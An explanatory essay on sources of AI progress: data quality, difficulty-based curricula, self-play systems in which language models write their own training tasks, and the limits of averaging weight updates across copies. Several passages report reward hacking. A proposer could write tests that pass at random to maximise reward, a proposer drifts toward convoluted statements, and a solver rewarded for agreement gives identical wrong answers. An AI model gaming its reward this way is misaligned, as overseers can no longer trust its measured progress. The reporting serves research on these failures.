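The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection started from scrapes of the whole internet, and its makers trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model. So the gain came both from much more text to choose from and from better selection.

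The measured joint gain from using the newest text and the newest recipe together was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. If the two gains were fully independent, the joint gain would be 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would therefore count some of the gain twice, as in the coin problem.

Mixing more kinds of text doesn't always help. The Pile, which combines 22 sources, including scientific papers, computer code and patents, did worse than the 2019 web pages. The benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so training on patents does little to improve a model's scores. A benchmark of programming problems might reverse the result.

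These experiments used very small models, which have little capacity to spare for useless text. A large model can absorb a lot of poor text and still learn from the good parts. It also needs far more text, and a strict filter might leave so little that the model has to train on it dozens of times. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* argues that this repetition works worse than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. A filter that saves a small model compute could therefore reduce a large model's final performance.

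The gains from filtering also run out once a developer has found the best existing text, because a filter can't produce more. But they could come quickly before then. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that automated researchers could find such improvements by training models on different data and comparing the results.

### How much "algorithmic progress" is better data

Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in compute and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything else. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, perhaps tenfold or more. It also warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost an order of magnitude, and that most of the progress might come from better data.

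The AI researcher Beren Millidge had argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. His main example is that the Chinese model Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, although their design and training method are practically identical. He admits that he is relying on experience and has no detailed evidence, and suggests testing the claim by training old and new designs on old and new data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* did roughly that on a small scale. It found that better data provided about 3.6 doublings of efficiency and better models about 1.9, so data accounted for about two-thirds of the gain.

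*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, gives a lower share, based on guesswork. Its example is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 but costs about 600 times less to train. The post attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to better engineering and 8 to better data. Leaving out hardware, data would account for slightly under half of the doublings in efficiency.

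Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Researchers often measure progress by how well models predict a fixed body of text. Better training data makes less difference to that than to benchmark scores, so it can't explain much of the progress measured this way. Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined estimates of this progress in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Their summary, *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, attributes 91% of the efficiency gains, extrapolated to the largest models of 2025, to two changes. One was the switch to the transformer, the design nearly all language models now use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both matter more as models grow. The finding suggests that small, steady algorithmic improvements contributed little, but it doesn't show that better data accounts for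 the rest.

A commenter on the blog post questioned whether the split between data and algorithms makes sense. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, learned from games it played against itself. Its training data improved because its algorithm did, so the gains could be credited to either. Similarly, a collection of reinforcement learning tasks is useless without an algorithm that can learn from them.

Even where the split makes sense, outsiders often lack the information to make it. Another commenter noted that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute that two model families from 2023 used to reach the same score on one benchmark, and saw this as evidence of better algorithms. The post's author replied that Gopher had also trained on about twenty times as much text from books.

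Statistical comparisons of released models also have problems. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that developers may choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their algorithms are. Outsiders who can't observe the quality of the algorithms may then credit compute for gains that came from algorithms, or the reverse. *Is there “Secret Sauce” in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models and found that compute explains 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. This is evidence against big secret advantages in data or algorithms among the leading developers, but it doesn't rule out large gains from methods that they all adopted at about the same time.

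Benchmark scores may also overstate what better data has achieved. Millidge compares recent models to a child whose parents have spent years preparing it for one exam. Developers pay experts to write questions and worked answers for the skills they want to improve, and benchmarks often test those same skills. Millidge thinks covering every human skill this way would be slow and very expensive, and the need for so much preparation made him expect human-level AI somewhat later.

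Forethought argues that a software intelligence explosion wouldn't need a growing supply of data, because software progress consists of getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data. This argument works for algorithms that learn more from each example, but less well for filters, which need a large pool of text to select from even though the model trains on less of it. If half or two-thirds of past progress came from better data, extrapolating the trend assumes that data will keep improving or that better algorithms will make up for any shortfall.

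### Tasks of middling difficulty

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* notes that many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement learning, where selection works differently. A model may learn nothing from a badly chosen task, whereas in pretraining it learns a little about language even from a badly chosen page.

Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2009 that a learner should concentrate on examples that are "neither too easy nor too hard". *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves et al., 2017) automated a version of this by choosing material according to how quickly the network was improving. In some cases, this method halved the time the network needed to reach a satisfactory level.

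One method of training today's language models has the model attempt each task several times and compares the attempts. Suppose it makes eight attempts, and a verifier scores each one 1 or 0. The training program subtracts the average score from each score. If four attempts succeed, the successes end up with +0.5 and the failures with −0.5, so the update to the model favours the successes. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every attempt ends up with 0 and the task contributes nothing to the update.

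If the model has a probability *p* of succeeding on each attempt, the chance that all eight agree is *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸.

| Pass rate | Chance that all eight attempts agree |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 20% or 80% | 17% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% |

The eight attempts are therefore almost always useful on a task with a 50% pass rate and almost always wasted on one with a 99% pass rate. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests rules for discarding tasks with very low or very high pass rates, including one that keeps only tasks the model currently passes between 20% and 80% of the time.

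To see how much compute this could save, suppose that 30% of the available tasks have a pass rate of 50% and the rest have pass rates of 1% or 99%. About 35% of tasks picked at random will give a useful comparison, but about 99% of those with a 50% pass rate will. A developer who picks only from that group therefore needs nearly two-thirds fewer attempts to get the same number of useful comparisons.

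This assumes that the developer already knows the pass rates. If the model has to attempt a task eight times before the developer can tell that the task is too easy, those attempts have already used the compute. Discarding the task still helps a little, because useful tasks can take its place in the batch and make the correction less noisy. To save the attempts as well, the developer has to predict the pass rate before the model attempts the task, for example from the model's results earlier in training. These predictions become less accurate as the model improves.

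Discarding hard tasks permanently could also lower the model's final level, because a task that it solves once in a hundred attempts may require exactly the skill it lacks. Learning from such a task takes a lot of compute, since even raising the number of attempts from eight to 64 only lowers the chance that they all fail from 92% to 53%. Returning to the task after the model has practised on easier ones often takes less. Selection can then raise the final level as well as save compute, as mixed-difficulty practice did in the arithmetic experiment by Ran-Milo and colleagues.

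A model that solved a task 50% of the time last week may solve it 99% of the time today, so a developer with a fixed collection of tasks will eventually run out of useful ones and need new ones of the right difficulty.

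## AI systems that make their own training tasks

Developers can pay people to write new training tasks, but a model can also write its own. If the model keeps its tasks at the right difficulty as it improves, the supply of tasks no longer depends on people, and premise 3 holds for whatever skills the tasks teach.

### Opponents, obstacle courses and mazes

This idea had its first big success in board games. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, with only the rules as input. Its opponent was always about as good as it was, so the games stayed informative from random moves to superhuman play, as tasks of middling difficulty do. The rules also determined who had won, so nobody had to grade the games.

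Most skills don't involve an opponent. POET, a system from 2019, instead generated exercises, which were obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. It made small random changes to existing courses and kept the new ones that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also tried walkers on each other's courses, because a walker stuck on one course could sometimes get past the difficulty with a gait learned on another. Some of the resulting courses were too hard for a walker to learn from scratch.

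PAIRED (2020) used a program to design mazes for a learner. It also trained a second learner and rewarded the designer for how much the second outscored the first, because a designer rewarded only for the first learner's failures could have built mazes with no way out. The designer got no reward for a maze that was impossible for both learners or easy for both, so it did best with mazes that the second learner could solve and the first couldn't solve yet.

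### How a language model sets its own exercises

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built a similar loop for language models. One model plays two roles, proposer and solver, and the software that runs Python programs acts as the verifier. For the simplest kind of task, the loop works like this:

1. The proposer sees a few earlier tasks and writes a new one, consisting of a short program and an input. For example, the program might add up the even numbers in a list, and the input might be the list 3, 4, 8.
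2. Python runs the program twice. If it crashes or gives two different outputs, the system discards the task. Otherwise, the output (12 in this case) becomes the correct answer.
3. The solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output, several times over.
4. Python compares each prediction with the correct answer, and the solver earns a reward for each match.
5. The proposer earns a reward that depends on *s*, the share of attempts that succeeded.
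6. The training program updates the model's weights using both rewards, and the loop starts again.

In the other two kinds of task, the solver has to find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. For every kind, the proposer's reward is:

reward = 1 − *s* if 0 < *s* < 1, and 0 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1

The proposer earns nothing when the solver fails every attempt, so tasks that are almost impossible usually earn it no reward, even though this formula seems to favour them. If the solver makes eight attempts and each succeeds with probability *p*, the average reward is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸. The second term removes the reward in cases where all eight attempts fail.

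| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Proposer's average reward |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 26% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

The proposer's reward peaks when the solver succeeds about 26% of the time. As the solver gets better at one type of task, the reward for that type falls, and the proposer has to write harder tasks to earn the same reward. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses the same incentive to train agents that answer questions with a search engine.

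### What the loops have achieved

Zhao and colleagues started the loop with a single program that returns its input unchanged. Their best model with 7 billion weights scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on tasks people had selected. Its average mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, even though every exercise was about code. Larger models gained more, improving overall by 5.7 points at 3 billion weights and 13.2 at 14 billion. A Llama model with 8 billion weights, which started out weaker, gained only 3.2. Practice may therefore mostly bring out abilities the model already has.

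*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) removed the outside verifier. One copy of a model, the proposer, writes mathematics questions in ordinary language, and another copy, the solver, answers each question ten times. The most common answer counts as correct. The solver then trains only on questions where three to seven of its ten answers matched that answer. The proposer earns the most reward when half of the solver's answers match it, and loses reward for writing questions that are similar to each other.

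In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied the loop to real software projects. Their model breaks a working program, for example by deleting part of the code, and weakens the project's tests so that they no longer catch the bug. The same model then tries to fix the program, given the tests that the repaired version must pass. Failed repairs are used as new bugs to fix. Wei and colleagues also trained the same model on the same projects using bug descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The self-made bugs gave better results throughout training.

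The longest of these runs is in theorem proving. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave a model 3,323 mathematical statements to prove in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. For each statement the solver hasn't proved yet, the proposer writes a simpler, related one as practice. A third role, the guide, scores each practice problem for relevance and clarity.

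| System | Starting model | Tasks | Gain | How long it kept improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion weights | Short Python programs | From 40.2 to 50.4 on average over nine coding and mathematics benchmarks | More than 200 training steps |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion weights | Mathematics questions | From 42.6 to 49.9 on average over seven mathematics benchmarks | Three rounds |
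| Wei and colleagues | Code World Model, 32 billion weights | Bugs in real software | 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two sets of software problems | The full run of 150 steps |
| Bailey and colleagues | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7 billion weights | Theorems in Lean | Projected to prove 7% more of the statements than ordinary reinforcement learning | 200 rounds |

The figures for Huang and colleagues come from their detailed results, while their abstract gives a slightly smaller gain of 6.5 points. The rounds aren't comparable, because a round in R-Zero includes only 15 updates to the solver, whereas in the theorem-proving run the solver attempts every statement eight times per round.

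Bailey and colleagues also report that after 200 rounds their self-play model had proved more of the statements than a model almost a hundred times its size, but the larger model had only four attempts at each statement, while the smaller one had about 1,600 as it trained on them. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same statements is a fairer comparison. It left 1,346 of them unproved, and the self-play model proved almost a tenth of those.

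Training the proposer contributed little in several of these experiments. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the final average fell by 1.4 points. In R-Zero, the score of the model with 8 billion weights rose from 48.6 to 52.1 with an untrained proposer and to 53.7 with a trained one, although training the proposer mattered more for the model with 4 billion. Wei and colleagues replaced their difficulty-based reward with one that depended only on whether a bug was valid, and the results were almost as good. They suspect that a single success rate, estimated from eight attempts, gives the proposer too little information about what made a bug hard. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) doesn't train its proposer.

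Wei and colleagues also found that fresh tasks helped. A solver trained only on valid bugs left over from earlier runs did worse than one trained alongside a proposer that made new ones. Most of the gain in these experiments therefore seems to come from practice on a changing supply of valid tasks, and less of it from fine control of their difficulty, which is the part most like good teaching.

### Wrong answers and broken questions

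A majority vote becomes less reliable as questions get harder. Huang and colleagues checked the vote on 200 questions from each round, using GPT-4o's answers as the standard. The vote was right on 79% of questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. By then, over a third of the answers the solver was learning were wrong.

But wrong answers don't fully explain why R-Zero stops working. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, started to get worse when about 71% of its answers were still right, while the model with 4 billion was still improving at about 49%. Some of the questions may also be faulty, with missing information or no correct answer. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) examines this by training solvers on matched sets of original and repaired questions.

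Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested whether it matters more to check the tasks or the answers. As in Absolute Zero, their model wrote Python programs and predicted what the programs would print. In some runs, a filter admitted only programs that ran without errors and gave the same output twice, while in others it admitted almost anything. They also varied whether the reward for predictions depended on the real output or only on how many of the model's 16 answers agreed with each other.

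With the filter, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%, even when agreement was the only reward. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under both rewards. When the reward was for agreement, the solver learned to give the same answer every time, and within about 200 steps it earned nearly full reward while getting almost everything wrong. When the reward depended on the real output, the training set filled up with programs whose output depended partly on chance, such as the order in which Python listed a set's members. The "correct" answer to such a task is arbitrary, so the solver can't learn anything from it.

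The damage can also be hard to notice. When the filter let through 5% of the bad programs, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate test questions held up until the filter let through about 40%.

Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the tasks matters more for stability than the choice of reward. This offers only limited encouragement for fields where answers are hard to check, because running a program to see whether it is a valid task also produces its answer. A field without a verifier wouldn't have this filter. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a model as judge, and Bailey and colleagues point out that people learn from problems they set themselves even though they check their own solutions imperfectly. But a model acting as judge can make the same mistakes as the solver, especially if both started as the same model.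 When Huang and colleagues used one model for both of R-Zero's roles, the majority answers were less accurate from the first round, and performance peaked after the first round instead of the third.

### Tasks that exploit the scoring

In Go, the only way to win more games is to play better, but Wei and colleagues point out that a proposer can earn its maximum reward without teaching the solver anything. If it wrote a test that passed at random 26% of the time, whatever the solver did, Absolute Zero's formula would give it the highest possible average reward throughout training. Running the test ten times on the same code would usually produce different results and expose the randomness. But the proposer could instead make the result depend on a scrambled version of the solver's code. The same code would then always get the same result, and the solver still couldn't improve its chances by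 writing better code.

Wei and colleagues describe this as a theoretical possibility, and note that even a very capable proposer might not find the trick if it didn't know how the training worked. Bailey and colleagues observed a milder version. When they removed the guide, the proposer drifted towards statements with long, convoluted conclusions, such as "either this or that or the other". Over 80% of its statements eventually had this form, compared with under 10% of the original set, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long. The solver could prove more of these practice statements than before, but it proved fewer of the target statements they were meant to prepare it for.

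The guide prevented this drift. According to curves fitted to the results, the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the original statements with the guide and 65.5% without it. This difference of 1.6 percentage points is small, but it is above the 1.1 points below which Bailey and colleagues advise caution. Tying each practice problem to an unproved statement mattered more. When both this tie and the guide were removed, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

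Both remedies depend on people. The statements to be proved came from a collection of human mathematics problems, and Bailey and colleagues wrote the guide's instructions after reading the proposer's output and noting its flaws. They expect the hardest problems to need a guide that learns during training, because the practice problems that help a solver change as it gets stronger. But the proposer might find new ways to exploit a guide that learns.

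Wei and colleagues recommend limiting the proposer's training and basing its tasks on large amounts of real material. This is almost the opposite of what worked for AlphaZero, which improved by exploiting the rules of its games as thoroughly as it could.

### Shrinking variety

A proposer can also meet its difficulty target without gaming it and still teach only one skill. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the proposer sets long multiplication problems and adds a few digits whenever the solver improves, which returns the success rate to its target. This can continue until the solver can't improve any further, without the proposer ever asking a geometry question.

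*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that R-Zero's proposer stagnates early, at about the time the solver stops improving. The paper suggests that games avoid this problem because their rules constrain both players, whereas no outside rule certifies that a question in ordinary language is difficult. The solver's answers can lose variety too. In one of Bailey and colleagues' experiments, the solver began to answer each problem nearly the same way every time. It then either always solved a given problem or always failed it, so hardly any problem earned the proposer a reward.

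One simple remedy is to penalise similar questions, as R-Zero does. When Huang and colleagues removed this penalty, the average mathematics score fell from 49.1 to 45.8. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), which trains a model on optimisation problems, limits how many problems can share the same type, number of variables and number of constraints. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), the proposer's reward depends on disagreement between several solvers, including one from a different model family. This change raised R-Zero's average on competition-style mathematics by 1.3 points.

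Material from real projects supplies variety that is hard to invent. When Wei and colleagues just asked for a bug, their model tended to make trivial one-line changes. Telling it to remove large pieces of code worked better, and having it also undo past changes from the project's history worked best. Those past changes include real fixes, so undoing them brings back mistakes that programmers actually made. *SWE-growth* (2026) also uses past changes to build new bugs, starting from the tasks that its solver failed in the previous round. A second model, which stays unchanged, attempts every bug with the same budget as the solver, much as PAIRED used a second learner. If that model can fix a bug that the solver can't, the bug is possible to fix.

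### Gains that level off

R-Zero made most of its progress in the first round. Its model with 4 billion weights scored 42.6 before training. In a run that Huang and colleagues tracked, it scored 48.1 after one round, 48.4 after two, 49.1 after three and 46.5 after four. Smaller models peaked earlier, so using a larger model seems to delay the decline but not prevent it. According to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), loops of this kind often stall or collapse after a few rounds.

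Researchers disagree about the cause. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) lists several explanations from earlier work, including proposers that exploit their reward and solvers whose answers lose variety. Another is that self-training only "sharpens" a model, making it more likely to give answers that were already likely. If that is right, the loop should stop improving the model once it reliably does what it could previously do some of the time.

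The theorem-proving run is the best evidence that developers can at least postpone the limit. With the guide and a training method that preserved the variety of the solver's answers, the model kept improving for 200 rounds. Training the proposer also mattered more in this longer run. When Bailey and colleagues left the proposer untrained, the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the proposer wrote, and fewer and fewer of the new problems were useful. The model also proved statements that ordinary reinforcement learning, starting from the same model, never managed to prove, which sharpening alone doesn't easily explain.

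Even so, the fitted curve levels off with about a third of the statements unproved. Pu and colleagues also found a ceiling in their stable runs, which they attribute to the proposer's limited ability to come up with new problems. Premise 4 requires each gain to make the next one come sooner. None of these experiments shows that, and in R-Zero the gains after the first round were much smaller. However, all four main experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, and a more capable proposer might keep producing new problems for much longer.

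### Can generated environments lead to general AI?

The computer scientist Jeff Clune, one of POET's inventors, argued in 2019 that AI systems that help create better AI may be the fastest route to general AI. His plan had three parts: learning the model's structure, learning the learning algorithm, and generating the environments in which the model learns.

Evolution is a precedent for the third part. It produced human intelligence without anyone choosing the problems that organisms faced, and those problems changed as the organisms did. People also can't write enough exercises for every skill that a general AI would need. Zhao and colleagues add that once AI exceeds human ability, it may learn little from exercises written by people. The experiment on software bugs modestly supports this view, since self-made exercises worked better than human-written ones there.

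Wei and colleagues make the main opposing argument with a thought experiment. Someone who could interact only with Python might learn every detail of the language, but they wouldn't learn most of what real software contains, because it doesn't follow from Python's rules. Likewise, a model that trains only on its own exercises can learn only what follows from its environment's rules and what it already knows. Their own system largely avoids this limit by training on real projects.

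The four language-model systems generated only tasks, not whole environments. Three of them relied on Python, a project's code or Lean, all built by people, to define a correct answer. R-Zero used a majority vote instead and had the shortest useful life of the four. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that formal mathematics made the proposer's job easier, because stating a theorem is enough to create a task and Lean supplies the reward. To teach a robot, a proposer would need to invent a goal, a simulator to pursue it in and a way to score the result.

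Theorem proving is therefore close to the best case for Clune's claim. Lean checks a proof just as reliably when nobody has proved the theorem before, so the verifier doesn't limit the system to human-level ability. The proposer can write endless statements and needs no outside input except computing power. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, also practises on problems that a language model writes. But Lean can't check whether a theorem is worth proving. Without good targets, a system could spend its time proving convoluted statements, like those Bailey and colleagues' proposer began to write.

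Running a small business is much harder to practise this way. Suppose a café sells 200 coffees a day at £3 each, and each costs £1 to make, so it earns £400 a day in profit. An AI manager considers raising the price to £3.50. If sales fall by 5%, profit rises to £475, but if they fall by 25%, it drops to £375. A simulator can mark the decision as right or wrong only if somebody has specified how customers react to the price. If that figure is wrong, the manager will learn the wrong price even after millions of simulated days, and a better learner will reach the same wrong price faster.

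A language model could simulate the customers in place of a formula. Its training data includes a great deal about how people behave, so it would have some basis for the simulation. But the AI manager would then be rewarded for whatever works on the simulated customers, even when it works only because the simulation is wrong. Wei and colleagues illustrate the problem with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. A purely self-interested player accepts any positive amount, so two AI systems that practised only against each other could settle on very uneven splits. People often reject such offers as unfair, so an AI manager that learned to negotiate this way might lose its suppliers.

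An AI that runs a café can practise much of the work without customers. A program can check whether the accounts balance, whether the rota covers every shift and whether the ordering software works. Training on tasks it makes itself could improve these skills quickly, while pricing, negotiation and taste would improve more slowly. Some people argue that only deployment supplies real problems for those slower skills. The café can use its own sales figures to correct its simulator, but it gets only one day's figures each day unless other cafés share theirs.

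## Copying and merging what is stored in a model's weights

A thousand cafés run by copies of the same AI manager would collect a thousand days' sales figures in one day. Suppose each copy's weights changed as it learned from its own café, which doesn't happen in ordinary use today. The owners would then have three ways to spread what the copies had learned.

They could copy one whole model. If the manager in Leeds does best, every other café installs the Leeds file and gets everything that manager learned, but loses whatever its own manager had learned.

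One way to merge what the copies learn is to average their updates. Suppose a thousand copies start the day with the same weights. At the end of the day, each copy sends the changes in its weights to a central computer, which averages them. Every copy then applies the average, which makes the copies identical again.

Copies that trained separately could also be merged. For example, one copy of an AI manager could spend a year learning about pricing while another learns to negotiate with suppliers, and then someone could combine their two sets of weights into one.

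| Method | What it requires | What the result contains |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a whole model | Hardware and software that can run the file | Everything one copy learned and nothing from the others |
| Averaging updates during training | The same architecture, and the same weights after each exchange | A blend of what all the copies learned since the last exchange |
| Merging copies trained apart | The same architecture and usually the same starting weights | Most of what each copy learned, if there aren't too many |

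A model's architecture is the layout of its calculation, such as the number and width of its layers. Averaging and merging both combine weights position by position, so each position has to do the same job in every copy. For example, one small network might have a unit 1 that responds to commas and a unit 2 that responds to digits, while in another, which started from different random weights, these roles are swapped. Both networks work equally well, but in their average each unit responds weakly to both commas and digits, so the merged network can't tell them apart.

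Copies that start from the same trained weights are usually easier to merge, because their corresponding units already serve the same functions. A shared start isn't always necessary, though. Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues showed in 2022 that separately trained image networks can sometimes be merged after their units are reordered.

### Hinton's argument

Hinton's case for digital minds concerns averaging. He sets out most of it in the abstract of a talk, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, and it has four premises:

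1. Many copies of exactly the same model can run on different hardware.
2. Each copy can study different data and work out how its weights should change.
3. The copies can average those changes, so each benefits from what all of them studied.
4. If the model has a trillion weights, each exchange carries on the order of a trillion bits, whereas a sentence carries about a hundred.

The trillion figure comes from an interview excerpt, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, and the figure of a hundred from a summary of his views, TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*. A long sentence might carry a few hundred bits on a more generous count, which hardly affects the comparison. Hinton concludes that digital systems share knowledge far better than people do. The abstract of a 2025 lecture, in University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, puts the advantage at a factor of millions.

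Premises 1 to 3 describe something that works. Premise 4 is also true, but it is about the size of the message, not the amount of knowledge in it.

Suppose a copy reads one sentence and computes an update of a trillion numbers. The update depends only on the sentence and the copy's earlier weights, which every other copy also has, so the others could compute the same update if they received the sentence instead. The trillion numbers therefore contain no more information about the world than the sentence does. Even ten thousand books of 500,000 characters each take up only 40 billion bits as plain text, far less than an update of a trillion numbers.

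The other copies receive the update without having to study, whereas a person who receives ten thousand books still has to read them. This is an advantage over people, but dividing a trillion bits by a hundred doesn't measure it.

Averaging also weakens whatever only one copy has learned. If one of a thousand copies working as managers discovers that a supplier is dishonest, and its training raises some weight by 1 while the other 999 copies leave that weight unchanged, the average change is 0.001. Developers can partly make up for this by taking bigger training steps when they average over more data, but a lesson that only one copy has learned may still need repeating. Hinton's 2023 remark that "whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it", reported by Brown in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, describes copying a whole model better than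 it describes averaging.

The larger problem for a takeoff argument is that developers already train large models this way. They split each batch of training data across many chips, average the resulting updates and apply the average to every copy of the model, a method called data parallelism. Hinton himself says this is why GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person. The benefit is therefore already part of the trend in AI progress and gives no reason to expect the trend to steepen. For the trend to steepen, copies would have to share more than they do now, for example what they learn from their work after release.

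The Korean-language OhmyNews article *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?") objects that models in public use don't learn in real time. It also asks what happens when one server's data would raise a weight and another's would lower it. Such conflicts are harmless when copies synchronise after every step, because examples in the same batch often call for opposite changes to a weight, and averaging keeps whatever most of them have in common. This second objection has more force against copies that have trained apart for a long time.

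### How many copies can usefully learn at once

Averaging mainly saves time rather than compute, and even the saving in time has a limit.

A bigger batch makes each update less noisy, just as a bigger sample makes an opinion poll more accurate. Asking 400 voters instead of 100 halves the typical error. But once the poll clearly shows who is ahead, asking another million people won't change the answer, and once the batch is big enough to show clearly which way the weights should move, using more copies to enlarge it adds almost nothing to that step.

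McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. Suppose developers want a model to reach a certain standard. They need some minimum number of steps even with unlimited batches, and some minimum number of examples even with tiny ones. Dividing the minimum examples by the minimum steps gives the critical batch size, *B*crit. For a batch of size *B*:

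steps = minimum steps × (1 + *B*crit/*B*)

examples = minimum examples × (1 + *B*/*B*crit)

The second line follows from the first because the number of examples is the number of steps times *B*. If *B* equals *B*crit, training takes twice the minimum steps and twice the minimum examples. If *B* is ten times *B*crit, it takes 1.1 times the minimum steps and 11 times the minimum examples.

Suppose the minimum is 10,000 steps, the critical batch size is 1,000, and each copy processes one example per step.

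| Copies | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |
| 1,000,000 | 10,010 | 10 billion |

Going from 100 copies to 1,000 cuts the number of steps by 82% and uses 1.8 times the compute. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts steps by another 45% and uses 5.5 times the compute. Going from 10,000 to a million cuts steps by only 9% and uses 91 times the compute. The total never falls below 10,000 steps, however many copies are used.

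Each training step starts from the weights that the last one produced, so the steps have to happen in sequence. Within a step, all the copies work from the same weights, so none of them can build on what the others are learning. Similarly, if a thousand pupils each spent an hour on a different page of an algebra book, they would cover the whole book between them, but most of them wouldn't understand their page because they hadn't read the earlier ones.

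McCandlish and colleagues tested the formula on eight kinds of task, and it fitted most of them well. The critical batch size ranged from 20 for a network that compressed pictures of house numbers to over 10 million for OpenAI's system for playing the team video game Dota 2. The Dota figure is a lower bound because they couldn't measure it fully. The critical batch size typically grew at least tenfold during training, because networks first learn the easy lessons that every example teaches.

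They also expected the critical size to be larger when rewards are rare or long delayed. If thousands of AI agents learned together from long jobs, more of them could therefore contribute before the returns fell. But the critical size would be larger because each job gives such noisy feedback, which also means that one agent on its own would learn very slowly.

### Newer measurements

The formula's derivation assumes a simpler training method than the one developers now use for language models. In practice, developers had often used a shortcut from the same work, which estimates the critical size from how much the updates from different examples differ. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) checked the shortcut by measuring the critical size directly. They took versions of OLMo, an open language model, saved at various points in its training. They trained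 each one on 2 billion more tokens with several batch sizes and looked for the largest batch size that did about as well as the smaller ones.

That size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The pattern was similar in models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The shortcut's estimates were too low by several orders of magnitude, so many more copies could learn together than those estimates implied. Merrill and colleagues used their measurements to train the smaller model with a batch that started small and doubled twice. This version was slightly better than the original at predicting text, after 43% fewer steps.

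If each copy reads one document between updates, this result means that about four thousand copies can learn together with little waste. More copies would be useful in a longer run. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights and defined the critical batch size as the point where training takes 20% more steps than it would with perfect parallelism. It depended mainly on the amount of training text and hardly at all on the size of the model. The critical batch size grows as the number of tokens to the power 0.47, according to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which used their results to choose batch sizes.

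Training on a hundred times as much text then allows a batch about nine times as big, but the run still needs about eleven times as many steps, one after another. So adding copies can let some of the extra work happen in parallel, but the run still takes longer.

Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, reached a slightly more favourable figure by asking which batch size gives the best model from a fixed amount of text. The best size grew as the amount of text to the power 0.57. With a hundred times as much text, it would be about fourteen times as big and the run would need about seven times as many steps. His formula for the model's prediction error is:

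error = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*M*^β + *C*/*K*^γ

Here *N* is the number of weights, *M* is the batch size in tokens, *K* is the number of steps, and the other letters are constants fitted to training runs. Adding copies increases *M*, which shrinks the third term, but only more steps can shrink the last term.

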